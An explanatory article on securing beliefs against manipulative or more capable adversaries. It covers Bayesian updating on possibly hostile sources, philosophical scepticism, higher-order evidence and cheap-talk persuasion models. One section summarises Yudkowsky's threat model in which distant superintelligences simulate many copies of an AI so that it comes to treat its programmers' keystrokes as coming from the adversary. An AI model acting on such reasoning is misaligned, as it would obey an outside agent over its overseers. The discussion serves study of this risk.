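# Epistemic Security Against Manipulative or More Capable Adversaries

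## What does it mean to secure one's beliefs against a more capable adversary?

A reasoner's beliefs are secure to the extent that another party cannot make them false or unfounded by shaping what the reasoner learns. This problem is common in ordinary life, as when a juror hears evidence that opposing lawyers have prepared, or a buyer inspects a car that the seller has had a week to clean. It becomes hard when the other party knows more than the reasoner, thinks faster, or has already influenced the sources the reasoner would check.

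An *adversary* is a party that chooses what the reasoner sees or hears to serve goals that differ from the reasoner's. It need not wish the reasoner harm; a seller, for example, only wants to make a sale. The reasoner is *bounded*, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing power and can consider only a limited number of hypotheses. In studies of this pair, economists call the reasoner the receiver, complexity theorists call it the verifier, and writers on debate call it the judge.

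"Epistemic security" is also a term in public policy. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) uses it for a society's collective ability to supply and use reliable information. A single reasoner faces the narrower question of what to believe, given the information it has received and who may have sent it.

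### Credence and Bayes' rule

Beliefs come in strengths. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence is whatever the reasoner learns that bears on the question, and the credence it held beforehand is its *prior*. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

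Here P(E | H) is the probability of getting that evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of getting it whether or not H is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same step as striking out every possibility the evidence rules out, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

A report is strong evidence for a hypothesis only if the reasoner would probably not have received it had the hypothesis been false. An adversary tries to make the report arrive whether or not the hypothesis is true.

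### Four ways to be more capable

The most familiar advantage is better information. Habryka (2025), in *Paranoia*, starts with the used-car market, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not. A low price is evidence of a bargain, but also evidence that the seller knows something bad about the car. Buyers therefore offer less, owners of good cars withdraw them, and in the extreme case only defective cars remain on sale.

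An adversary may also have an advantage in computation. A chess master and a beginner see the same pieces and know the same rules, but the master sees a trap that the beginner misses.

A third advantage is the ability to predict the other agent. In Habryka's *Diagonalization* (2025), one agent is "strictly more competent" than another if it can easily predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being predicted. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one as part of the environment and choose whichever input produces the reaction it wants. Habryka concedes that this definition is extreme and runs into the limits of what anyone can compute. Milder cases are common, such as a shop that can predict which discount will bring a given customer back.

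Finally, an adversary can be more capable by controlling the reasoner's evidence. In *Paranoia*, a car buyer would naturally pay for an inspection, but the salesman also owns the inspection business and the firm that certifies the inspectors. Even a buyer who is cleverer than the salesman may then have no independent way to check the car.

*Epistemic Domination* (Harris, 2023) names the one-sided form of this last advantage. One party epistemically dominates another when it can control what evidence the other gets and the other has no comparable control in return. Parents typically have this power over their children, since they choose the school and the books in the house, and most of a child's evidence comes from or through them. They have it whether or not they use it. The power also comes in degrees, so a teacher has a weaker and more temporary form of it over the same child. Two partners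 who depend on each other for information do not dominate each other, however much they influence each other. Each has a reason to cooperate because the other can help or hurt in return, and a partner who tries to manipulate the other still relies partly on the other's reports to understand the situation.

Because domination is a capacity, a reasoner can be insecure even if nobody has ever misled it. Harris also points out that a dominant party can weaken a belief the reasoner held on good grounds, for instance by offering misleading reasons to distrust a sound source, so it can do harm without instilling a false belief. Even discovering that someone else controls one's evidence can cause doubt, and Descartes's deceiver is the most famous example.

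### What an adversary can manipulate

The crudest way to manipulate someone's beliefs is to give them false evidence. For example, a car seller might wind back the odometer or forge a service record. Harris puts doctored photographs and fabricated video in the same category.

True evidence can also mislead when an adversary has selected it. A company that reports its good quarters in large type and its bad ones in a footnote has not lied. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the effect with a die. A speaker rolls a fair die in secret and can announce only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin to choose between them when the result is 3 or 4. If the speaker announces {1, 2, 3, 4}, the right credence in 3 is 1/6, because in 6,000 rolls the speaker will announce that set about 3,000 times, and the result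 will be 3 in only about 500 of those. Most people with some training in probability would give 3 a credence of 1/4 if they heard the announcement without knowing how the speaker chose it.

The listener mistakenly conditioned only on the result being in the lower set, and not on the speaker choosing to announce that set. If the speaker announces the lower set with probability α when the result is a 3 or a 4, the right credence in a 3 is α/(2 + 2α). This can be anything from 0 to 1/4, depending on α, even though the announcement is the same.

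An adversary can change a reasoner's beliefs without altering the data, by changing the model the reasoner uses to interpret them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an estate agent who tells buyers that prices in a neighbourhood are high "because of the schools". The buyers already knew the prices, and the agent gives them a particular way to interpret them. In a worked example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If the investor assumes a constant success rate across all five, with every rate equally likely beforehand, the forecast probability that the sixth company will succeed is 57%. If the investor accepts the entrepreneur's suggestion that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, the forecast rises to 80%.

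Worse, the suggestion passes the reasonable-looking test of preferring whichever model makes the data more probable. The five results have a probability of 1.7% under the constant rate, which is the truth in this example, and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's story, so an investor who uses this test will choose the false model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a rather naive investor, who makes no allowance for the entrepreneur composing the story after seeing the results. A more suspicious investor would demand a better fit from an interested party, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold qualitatively in that case.

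The last target is the reasoning process. For example, a caller claims to be from the bank and says that thieves are emptying the account, so the customer must move the money within ten minutes. The lie works largely because the deadline leaves no time to hang up and ring the branch. Habryka compares such situations to aerial dogfights as described by John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force. Boyd held that each pilot observes, orients, decides and acts in a loop, and that the pilot who acts before the opponent has finished the loop wins.

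### A source that may be an adversary

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 50% in a claim H and asks a source whether H is true. An honest source answers correctly 90% of the time, whether H is true or false, but with probability q the source is an adversary that always says "yes". The reasoner hears "yes" with probability 0.9(1 − q) + q if H is true, and with probability 0.1(1 − q) + q if H is false. Because the prior is even, the credence after a "yes" is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to (0.9 + 0.1q)/(1 + q).

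If there is no chance that the source is an adversary, a "yes" moves the reasoner's credence to 90%. If the chance is 20%, a "yes" moves it only to about 77%, and if the chance is 50%, to about 63%. A "no" moves it to 10% in every case, because only an honest source says "no".

Now change the adversary's habits and nothing else. Instead of always saying "yes", it always lies.

| Probability that the source is an adversary | Credence in H after "yes", if the adversary always says "yes" | Credence in H after "yes", if the adversary always lies |
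|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 45% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, a "yes" is evidence against H. So before the reasoner can calculate a posterior, it needs a value for q and a description of the adversary's strategy, and Bayes' rule provides neither. In the economists' model of Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's rule for generating evidence, but a car buyer doesn't know the seller's.

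Asking again is of limited use. Suppose the adversary always says "yes", q is 0.2, and the honest source's mistakes are independent. A second "yes" raises the credence to 80%. After ten, it has fallen to 71%, because an honest source would probably have made a mistake by then. With further "yes" answers, it falls towards the reasoner's starting credence of 50%.

The reasoner could try to learn how far to trust the source as the reports come in. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two well-known models of such learning. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser that says "yes" with a fixed probability; if that probability is 1, the randomiser is the yes-sayer above. Olsson's model covers the whole range from perfect reliability to consistent lying. The paper simulated agents of both kinds, which started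 with a trust of about two thirds and a credence of 50% in the claim, then each received ten reports from one source. Neither kind could learn that a consistent liar was lying, and both were about as accurate as an agent that never revised its trust.

These agents could learn the truth only through the source. They could only check whether its reports agreed with one another and with what they already believed, and a consistent liar does well on that test. Telling the Olsson agents in advance how often claims of this sort are true helped them against liars, though large errors remained over much of the range. The solution is to compare a source's past reports with known outcomes, which is how a manufacturer learns the accuracy of a pregnancy test. This works less well against an adversary that can tell the truth until the stakes are high enough.

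Some adversaries may do more damage than a consistent liar. *Lying more or less* reports exploratory simulations in which a Bayesian agent estimated a coin's bias by watching the tosses while a liar fed it misleading predictions. Over the longer run, partial lies damaged the agent's beliefs more than outright lies did.

### Three standards of security

A reasoner might want to *detect* manipulation as it happens. It might want *soundness*, a term from complexity theory, which means that no source, however capable, can get a false claim past the reasoner's check except with a small, known probability. Or it might settle for *limiting the loss* it suffers if manipulation succeeds.

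The die example illustrates a limit on loss. Van Ommen and colleagues treat the speaker as an opponent who picks the set that makes the listener's task hardest, and look for the credences that do best against the worst rule the speaker could follow. They score the listener by the logarithm of the credence it gave to the true result, so confident errors are penalized most. On hearing {1, 2, 3, 4}, the listener should then give 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, with the mirror image for the other set. The expected penalty is about 1.92 bits whatever rule the speaker follows, against 2 bits for a listener who spreads credence evenly over the announced set. A listener who assumes that the speaker always announces the lower set on a 3 or a 4 reduces the expected penalty to 1.67 bits if the assumption is right. If the speaker does the opposite, this listener has given zero credence to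 something that happens one time in three, and the penalty is unlimited. The cautious listener does not need to know which rule the speaker is using. Van Ommen and colleagues add that speakers who aim to be as uninformative as possible are rare, but the limit holds for a harmless speaker as well as for a hostile one.

Detecting manipulation does not guarantee that a person will avoid false beliefs or losses. Someone who knows that a company selects its figures may still draw a false conclusion from them because they don't know how it selects them. The buyer who discovers the altered odometer a month after the sale has detected the fraud, but only after believing the false mileage and losing money.

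A sound check may not detect manipulation, because an adversary can send only true claims through it. An estate agent who gives a buyer certified sale prices for only the three most expensive houses on the street will pass any test of accuracy, and the buyer may overpay without noticing. Soundness can also come from rejecting too much. A person who believes nothing that anyone says will never accept a false claim, but will also ignore a true warning that the building is on fire.

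A saver who never puts more than a twentieth of her money into any one fund can lose at most that twentieth to a fraudulent fund, even if she believes everything its manager tells her. This limit protects her even though she has neither detection nor soundness.

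## Can a reasoner tell from the inside that it is being deceived?

A car buyer who distrusts one garage's inspection can take the car to a second garage, and to a third if the seller has bribed the second too. The sceptical argument in philosophy considers a case where no honest source is left, because the deceiver controls everything the reasoner could consult, including its senses and memory.

1. A perfect deceiver makes every check return the result it would return if there were no deception.
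2. A check can count against deception only if its result would be different, or would probably be different, under deception.
3. So no check counts against a perfect deceiver, and the reasoner cannot exclude one by checking.
4. To know anything about the world, the reasoner must first exclude a perfect deceiver.
5. So the reasoner knows nothing about the world.

Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, puts the first three lines in terms of probability. His example is a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat while a computer feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. Any evidence the brain could obtain is equally probable whether or not the brain is in a vat. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so by Bayes' rule the evidence does not change the brain's credence that it is in a vat.

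This does not make deception likely. A reasoner that starts out assigning a one-in-a-million probability to a perfect deceiver can reasonably keep that estimate for life. But its confidence that there is no such deceiver comes entirely from its prior, not from any checking it has done.

Ordinary dreams do not meet this standard of perfection, which the sceptic's argument requires. Leitz cites the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who reports that she can test whether she is awake during lucid dreams. For instance, a dreamer can often push a hand through a solid object and cannot get a stable reading from a clock.

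### Descartes and the sum of two and three

The most famous version of the argument is in Descartes's *First Meditation* (1641). He resolved to withhold belief from anything he could find a reason to doubt. His senses had misled him about small or distant things, and while asleep in bed he had been convinced that he was sitting by the fire. Neither experience seemed to give him a reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

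Descartes then considered that an all-powerful God could have made him go wrong whenever he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. God's goodness is no guarantee against this, since even a good God evidently lets him go wrong sometimes. Someone who thinks he came about by chance is no better off, because the less powerful his origin, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always wrong.

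Descartes introduced the "evil spirit, supremely powerful and cunning" only after these arguments, and for a practical purpose. His old beliefs kept creeping back, so he decided to imagine that a spirit was devoting all its efforts to deceiving him. He might not discover any truth this way, but he could avoid accepting falsehoods by withholding his assent. This required him to reject almost everything. He could do so because, as he remarked, he was concerned for the moment with knowledge and not with action, whereas a juror or a pilot has to act.

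Descartes's doubt about arithmetic goes further than his doubt about whether he is sitting by the fire, because a deceiver that can make someone miscount the sides of a square can also make them misjudge whether a check has passed.

In the Second Meditation, Descartes finds one belief that no deceiver could make false. A deceiver must have someone to deceive, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. To recover his other beliefs, he argues that God exists and is no deceiver, so whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. He explains in the synopsis of *Meditations on First Philosophy* that he argues for God's existence in the Third Meditation and could not prove the truth of clear and distinct ideas before the Fourth. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian whose objections Descartes published with the book, objected that this order made the reasoning circular. Descartes accepts the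 steps of his proof of God because he perceives them clearly, yet he needs God to guarantee that what he perceives clearly is true.

Descartes replied that he needs no guarantee for what he is clearly perceiving now, only for what he remembers having clearly perceived. If this works, it confines the problem to memory. But he had earlier worried that he might be deceived while adding two and three. He may be unable to disbelieve a step while he attends to it, but a deceiver with power over his mind could have caused that inability. His proof of God is also a check that relies on the faculties he set out to test.

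### A demon that leaves beliefs true

In 2010 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer described a "debasing demon" that, unlike Descartes's demon, can threaten all knowledge while leaving every belief true. It makes someone believe something as a blind guess, then gives them the impression that they reasoned their way to it. *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, by Bondy and Carter, sets out Schaffer's three premises: knowledge requires a belief that the believer has properly based on the evidence, any belief can arise on an improper basis, and a belief that arises this way can always seem to the believer later to have been properly based.

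Suppose an accountant remembers adding a column of figures and getting the right total, but she never did the addition. A demon put the total into her head, along with a false memory of adding. Because the total is correct, it will match the bank's and any other honest record, so comparing them won't reveal the deception. She can try to add the column again, but the demon can interfere in the same way.

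The debasing demon therefore bears on inference more directly than Descartes's deceiver does. Descartes's deceiver can spoil an inference by making its conclusion false, which an outside comparison could in principle reveal. The debasing demon leaves the conclusion true but stops the person from reaching it by inference. Comparing a source's past reports with known outcomes, which works against a consistent liar, would find no errors here. The demon can debase even the belief "I exist", since a person could believe that truth on a guess.

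Bondy and Carter argue that such a demon is impossible. Their argument depends on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On one account, the believer only has to think the reason is a good one. The accountant thinks the figures are a good reason for her total, so her belief is based on them after all. On another account, the reason must cause the belief through the believer's own habits of thought. A demon's meddling is not one of her habits, so she does not hold the belief for any bad reason the demon supplied.

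Cunningham replies in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism* that the victim's belief need not be based on a reason. Prejudice or wishful thinking can sustain a belief while the believer sincerely cites evidence for it. This seems right, and it can happen without a demon. A juror who votes to acquit because he likes the defendant's face may honestly tell the others that the alibi convinced him.

Conee (2015), in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, grants that the demon is possible but argues that it does not strengthen any case for scepticism. Bondy and Carter point out that a sceptic who invokes the demon still has to show that nobody can rule it out and that knowledge requires ruling it out. Schaffer seems to accept that knowledge requires this but does not assert that nobody can do it, so he never drew the sceptical conclusion himself. The claim that nobody can rule the demon out is the one that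 matters to a reasoner that wants to verify its inferences. It is hard to see what check could refute that claim, since interpreting a check requires another inference.

### Externalists, dogmatists and Putnam

Most replies to the sceptic dispute the fourth line of the argument rather than the first three. Cunningham shows where they can dispute it by reconstructing the case against perceptual knowledge from three principles. The first is that a perceiver's evidence contains only what she could know even if she were deceived, which is little more than how things look. The second is that to know something, she needs evidence that favours it over every scenario in which it is false. The third is that she must be in a position to know that she is not deceived before she can know anything by looking.

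Externalists hold that whether someone knows something can depend on facts she cannot check, such as whether her eyes are working. In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, Williamson defends a form of this view that denies the first of the three principles. On his view, a person who sees a hand has the hand itself as part of her evidence. A deceived person only seems to have it, so she has less evidence than she thinks. He compares this to the difference between message and noise on a communication line, where the same pattern of waves can be all message or all noise, depending on what caused it.

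If this is right, the ratio of 1 in Leitz's example is wrong, because a brain in a vat never has "I see a hand" among its evidence. But the brain would believe it had that evidence and would record the check as passed. Externalism therefore rejects the demand for verification rather than meeting it. On this view, people know a great deal if nobody is deceiving them, which is in doubt when an adversary may be present.

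Externalism about justification also faces the new evil demon problem, which Leitz traces to work by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer in 1983. On the simplest externalist theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose someone has exactly your experiences and habits of reasoning, but a demon causes her experiences. The theory counts her beliefs as unjustified because her processes produce falsehoods, even though she seems as reasonable as you are.

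Williamson answers by judging the deceived person and her beliefs separately. She has the same good dispositions as you but is in conditions where they fail, so she is no less rational, though her beliefs are less justified. Others would say that her beliefs are justified but false. On both accounts, she has reasoned as well as anyone could and is wrong about nearly everything, so reasoning well does not by itself protect a person from a deceiver.

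Dogmatists in epistemology, whose view descends from G. E. Moore's, reject the third principle. Moore argued for the existence of external objects by holding up his hands. On the modern version of his view, if it looks to someone as if there is a hand, she may believe there is one unless she has a reason to doubt it. She does not first have to show that nobody is deceiving her. As a policy, this means trusting by default without demanding verification, and most of daily life depends on such trust.

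Some Moorean arguments go further and infer from the hand that there is no deceiver. Probability theory counts against that inference. Suppose a buyer has a 1% credence that the seller rigged the fuel gauge to read full, and an honest gauge would read full half the time. If she looks and it reads full, her credence that the gauge is rigged rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%, so she can't use the reading as evidence that the gauge is honest. She can still reasonably be 98% confident that it is, but only because she was 99% confident before she looked.

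Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, disputes Adam Leite's claim that common sense can neutralise scepticism. Wright argues that the best sceptical paradoxes arise within common sense, and he develops one that challenges whether we are in a position to *claim* knowledge, rather than whether we have it. Someone who vouches that her evidence has not been tampered with is claiming knowledge, so she needs more than permission to trust appearances.

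Hilary Putnam's 1981 argument is the only one of these replies meant to supply the missing proof. He started from the view that a word refers to something only if its users have had the right kind of causal contact with it. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact with real vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the images that the computer produces. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it means that it is a brain in one of those image-vats, which is false. The sentence is also false when someone outside a vat thinks it, so it is false whoever thinks it.

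Putnam's argument depends on a disputed theory of reference and covers only brains that have always been in vats. If scientists had removed someone's brain last night, her words would keep their old meanings, and her fear that she was a brain in a vat would be true. Leitz notes that Putnam used the example to support a thesis about meaning, not knowledge. The argument also fails as a check in the sense of line 2, since a brain in a vat can go through the same steps and feel the same relief. It also doesn't help against a debasing demon, which could leave someone holding Putnam's conclusion only as a guess.

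### Evidence that one's own reasoning has failed

A perfect deceiver leaves no trace, but reasoners often get signs that something is wrong with their thinking. Philosophers call such signs *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about whether one's reasoning is working properly rather than about the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer or the other 99% likely, and she correctly concludes that they support having enough. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the victim feeling clear-headed. At that altitude, pilots doing such calculations get the right answer only half the time.

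Many philosophers think that Aisha should lower her credence in her conclusion to about 50%. They usually add that she must set aside the calculation when she judges how much to trust it. Otherwise she could argue that her evidence supports having enough fuel, that she reached that answer, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia.

Others think she should keep it, because her gauges read as they did before and her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. Some of these philosophers hold that she should dismiss the worry about hypoxia altogether, which looks dogmatic, especially if she has passengers. Others hold that she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that someone who did this repeatedly could count each of her conclusions as a success, build up an excellent track record and decide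 that she had never been impaired.

Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield both point out that giving up the conclusion also has a drawback, since it would make a perfect reasoner less accurate by moving her away from what her evidence supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schoenfield responds by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who must leave at 10:30 but always runs late does better to plan to leave at 10:00. Likewise, a pilot who may be impaired cannot simply plan to reason correctly, so she does better to plan to discount her own answer. This approach suits a bounded reasoner, who knows in advance that it will make mistakes.

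Aisha's hypoxia gives people on the ground no reason to doubt the same figures. She can therefore do better than settling at 50% if she radios her readings to someone with enough oxygen and can trust both the radio and that person.

Williamson describes a competent mathematician who proves a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy, but she cannot quite follow their explanation. In fact the proof is valid, and the colleagues have hidden their own mistake behind sophisticated bluster. Williamson thinks that if she keeps her belief because she sees how the proof works, she may well know the theorem. But she would know it only because she tends to ignore well-qualified critics, a tendency that will lead her astray in many other cases. If she defers to her colleagues, she shows a better disposition but no longer knows the theorem.

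How far she should defer to her colleagues also depends on whether they might be adversaries. Suppose that nine in ten of her proofs at this level are valid, and that an honest panel rejects 95% of invalid proofs and 5% of valid ones. A rejection should lower her credence in the proof from 90% to about 32%. If there is a 30% chance that the panel agreed beforehand to reject the proof whatever its merits, her credence should fall only to about 76%.

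An adversary who can stage expert disagreement can make a person who always defers give up any true belief, but never deferring would leave her vulnerable to one who can get her drunk or starve her of oxygen. Unlike Aisha, the mathematician can write her proof in steps small enough for a machine to check. The interactive proofs of complexity theory take that idea much further.

### When the doubt covers everything

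Aisha doubts her fuel calculation but still trusts her reading of the altimeter. Suppose instead that an adversary convinces her that all her reasoning is corrupted. She reached that conclusion by reasoning, so if it is true, she can't trust the argument that led her to it and has no reason to accept it. But if she drops the conclusion, she goes back to trusting her reasoning, including the argument that convinced her, and that argument leads her to doubt all her reasoning again.

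Some philosophers infer from this instability that nobody can have good reason to doubt all of their reasoning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that doubt comes in degrees, and if the extreme case is impossible, it is unclear what to make of doubt that covers nearly everything. The instability also doesn't show that a person's reasoning is sound, just as a drunk man's inability to construct a consistent argument that he is drunk doesn't show that he is sober.

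Adam Elga argues that doubt of this kind can only be local. To judge that all her moral beliefs are unreliable, for example, a person would have to set them all aside, which would leave her too little to judge their reliability with. David Christensen and Katia Vavova ask what a reasoner should do when it has no independent evidence either way. If it must give up any belief for which it lacks independent reason to trust itself, scepticism follows. They avoid this by requiring it to give up a belief only when it has good independent reason to think itself mistaken. That rule is sensible for someone worried about tiredness or bias, but it is weak against an adversary, because a deceiver who controls the evidence can prevent the reasoner from ever finding such a reason.

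### An adversary that makes deception probable

A reasoner with a low prior for deception can tolerate the possibility of a perfect deceiver, since nothing it observes will make deception seem more likely. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, considers an adversary that tries to raise this prior. The adversary, a far more capable AI elsewhere in the universe, runs many simulated copies of an AI on Earth, in surroundings that the Earth AI cannot distinguish from its own.

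If an adversary simulates N copies of an AI, and the AI gives equal credence to being each copy and the original, its credence that it is a copy is N/(N + 1). With 999 copies, that is 99.9%. The adversary controls what is true inside the simulations, so it controls what is true in the AI's most probable surroundings, without touching the original's sensors or sending it a message. For example, an AI built to do what its programmers want might conclude that the keystrokes it receives come from the adversary. The simulations take some computing power, but they could give the adversary influence over whatever the original later controls.

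Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the attack to work. The weaker AI must reason about itself as one physical thing among others and ask what causes its sensations. It must think that distant AIs probably care about what happens in its part of the universe, and that they consider how their choices correlate with its predictions of them. And it must have goals that refer to the causes of its sensations, so that changing its beliefs about those causes changes what it does. The immediate harm comes from the weaker AI's own model of the adversary, so the adversary doesn't need to run the simulations if the weaker AI already expects them.

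He suggests that designers should, for most systems, try to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. One commenter on the version published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, argues that this is futile because humans can imagine such scenarios and a sophisticated AI will too.

One of two objections to the argument in the same discussion is that an AI that keeps acting on the belief that it is in a simulation, and keeps turning out to be wrong, should learn from its failures by about the hundredth. The reply is that if the adversary really is running a million copies, the AI is not making a mistake, and a procedure for removing false beliefs will not remove this one. The reply has force, because an adversary could give every copy the same uneventful history as the original until the one decision the adversary cares about. The AI's uneventful past would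 then be no evidence that it is the original.

The other objection is that an ideal reasoner need not treat every possible copy of itself as equally likely to be itself. AIXI, a theoretical model of such a reasoner, divides its credence among all computable ways of predicting its observations. Some fairly simple ones don't involve the simulation argument, and these keep some credence however many copies the adversary runs. This limits the AI's credence that it is in a simulation, but a limit of 99% would still allow it to consider deception much more likely than not.

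The argument also allows for more than one adversary. Suppose that two adversaries each run 500 simulated copies of the same AI, which chooses whatever action has the best expected result. One rewards its copies for opening a gate, and the other punishes its copies equally for opening it. The two incentives cancel, so the AI's decision depends on what opening the gate would do in the real world, even though the AI thinks it has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being there. If the first adversary adds 100 copies, the AI again has a reason to open the gate, and the second adversary has a reason to add copies of its own. This continues until one of them can't run more copies or they agree on a demand that suits both. Meanwhile, the rivalry may keep either adversary from controlling what the AI does, but each added copy makes the original AI more confident in its false belief that it is a simulation.

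### A deceiver with limits

Real adversaries control only some channels, must spend resources on each forgery, and make mistakes. Line 1 of the sceptical argument is therefore false for such adversaries, and checking is worth the trouble.

Passed checks are evidence against deception if a deceiver would sometimes fail them. Suppose a deceiver has a 5% chance of failing each check, independently of the others, and every check passes if there is no deception. A reasoner who starts with a 50% credence in deception should lower it to about 26% after twenty passed checks and about 4% after sixty. If the deceiver never failed a check, the credence would stay at 50%. The calculation requires a rough idea of how often the deceiver fails. It also assumes that failures are independent, but a forger who works from one consistent story may fail every check or none.

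The cost of forging evidence also helps a reasoner that chooses its checks unpredictably. Suppose that ten records show a car's true mileage and the seller can afford to forge only eight. If he can guess which records the buyer will ask for, he will forge those. But if she picks three at random, she has a 53% chance of finding at least one genuine record. The chance rises to 78% with five picks and 100% with nine.

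Reasoners often detect deception by noticing that one record doesn't fit the others, but the mismatch doesn't show which record is true. Suppose a buyer checks nine records, and eight of them are forgeries that agree with each other. The genuine record is the odd one out, so if she goes with the majority, she will believe the forgeries.

A deceiver with limited resources gains most by controlling a channel that all the others pass through. A seller who cannot afford to forge ten records may still be able to bribe the one mechanic who reads them to the buyer. A person's memory may also be such a channel, since someone who misremembers what she found will draw the wrong conclusion even from ten honest records.

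## How far can an adversary mislead a reasoner who knows its strategy?

A buyer who knows how a seller chooses which records to forge is in a much better position than one who only suspects forgery. Most game theory about persuasion assumes the weaker party has this knowledge. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only fully rational receivers, who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. Such a receiver lacks the speaker's private information but knows what the speaker would say in each situation.

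The damage a sender can still do depends on its options. In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything at no cost, and the receiver can't check it. In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical studies of direct communication into these two groups. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender publicly commits to a way of generating evidence and must report whatever it produces.

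### Cheap talk

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on a bridge, and only her engineer knows the right amount, θ. She considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she spends a, her loss is (a − θ)². The engineer wants her to overspend by b, his *bias*, so his loss is (a − θ − b)². Both of them know b.

If the minister believed any figure he gave, he would say θ + b. Knowing this, she would subtract b, and he would then add 2b. So exact figures can't be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party can do better by changing only its own.

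Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the engineer can credibly communicate only which of several intervals θ lies in. To see why, suppose his messages can lead the minister to spend either a₁ or a larger amount a₂. He prefers the amount closer to θ + b, so he is indifferent at a single value θ*, where θ* + b is halfway between a₁ and a₂. Below θ* he sends the message that leads to a₁, and above it the message that leads to a₂, so the values of θ that lead to each amount form an interval.

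The amounts also can't be close together. The minister spends the average of the values consistent with the message, so a₁ is at most θ*. The engineer's ideal amount at θ* is therefore at least b above a₁. Because that ideal is halfway between a₁ and a₂, the two amounts are at least 2b apart, and only a limited number can fit between 0 and 1. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the 1982 paper's proof, but the theorem still holds.

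With two intervals that meet at c, the minister spends c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". The engineer must be indifferent when θ = c, so

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the minister spends either 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65.

"High" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "low" because the engineer's bias makes him keener to say it. Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. A bias of 0.1 therefore allows only two intervals, whereas a bias of 0.01 allows seven. When b reaches 1/4, the cut falls to 0 and the "low" interval disappears, so the minister learns nothing and spends 0.5 whatever the engineer says.

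With b at 0.1, the minister's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she had no adviser. She can still be badly wrong about a particular bridge, since she spends 0.65 on one that needs 0.31. But her estimate is right on average after either message. Her distrust also hurts the engineer, whose average loss is 0.041 but would be 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth.

A minister who believed everything the engineer said would do better than one who understood his strategy. She would overspend by at most 0.1, so her squared error would never exceed 0.01. The sophisticated minister could do better still if the engineer kept adding 0.1, because she could subtract it. But he knows she would, so he changes what he says, which leaves her worse off than the minister who believes him.

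The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that talking over several rounds improves what the two parties can achieve for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, so some information can get through even when b is above 1/4.

Cheap talk is worthless to the receiver if the two parties' interests are directly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses. It is also worthless if the sender wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, like a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Even if the parties' interests are identical, the game always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them informative.

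A sender who always wants the same thing can sometimes be credible about comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who gets the same payment whichever one a customer buys. Each product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value to her of buying nothing, which only she knows. If the seller says nothing useful, she buys with probability 1/2. If he tells her which product is better, its expected value is 2/3, and she buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to lie about which is better, although she would rightly ignore him if he said that both were excellent. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, since a small private preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

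### When silence is bad news

Suppose every restaurant in a town has a hygiene certificate with a score from 1 to 5, and the five scores are equally common. An owner can display the certificate or hide it but can't alter it. Diners pay more if they expect a higher score.

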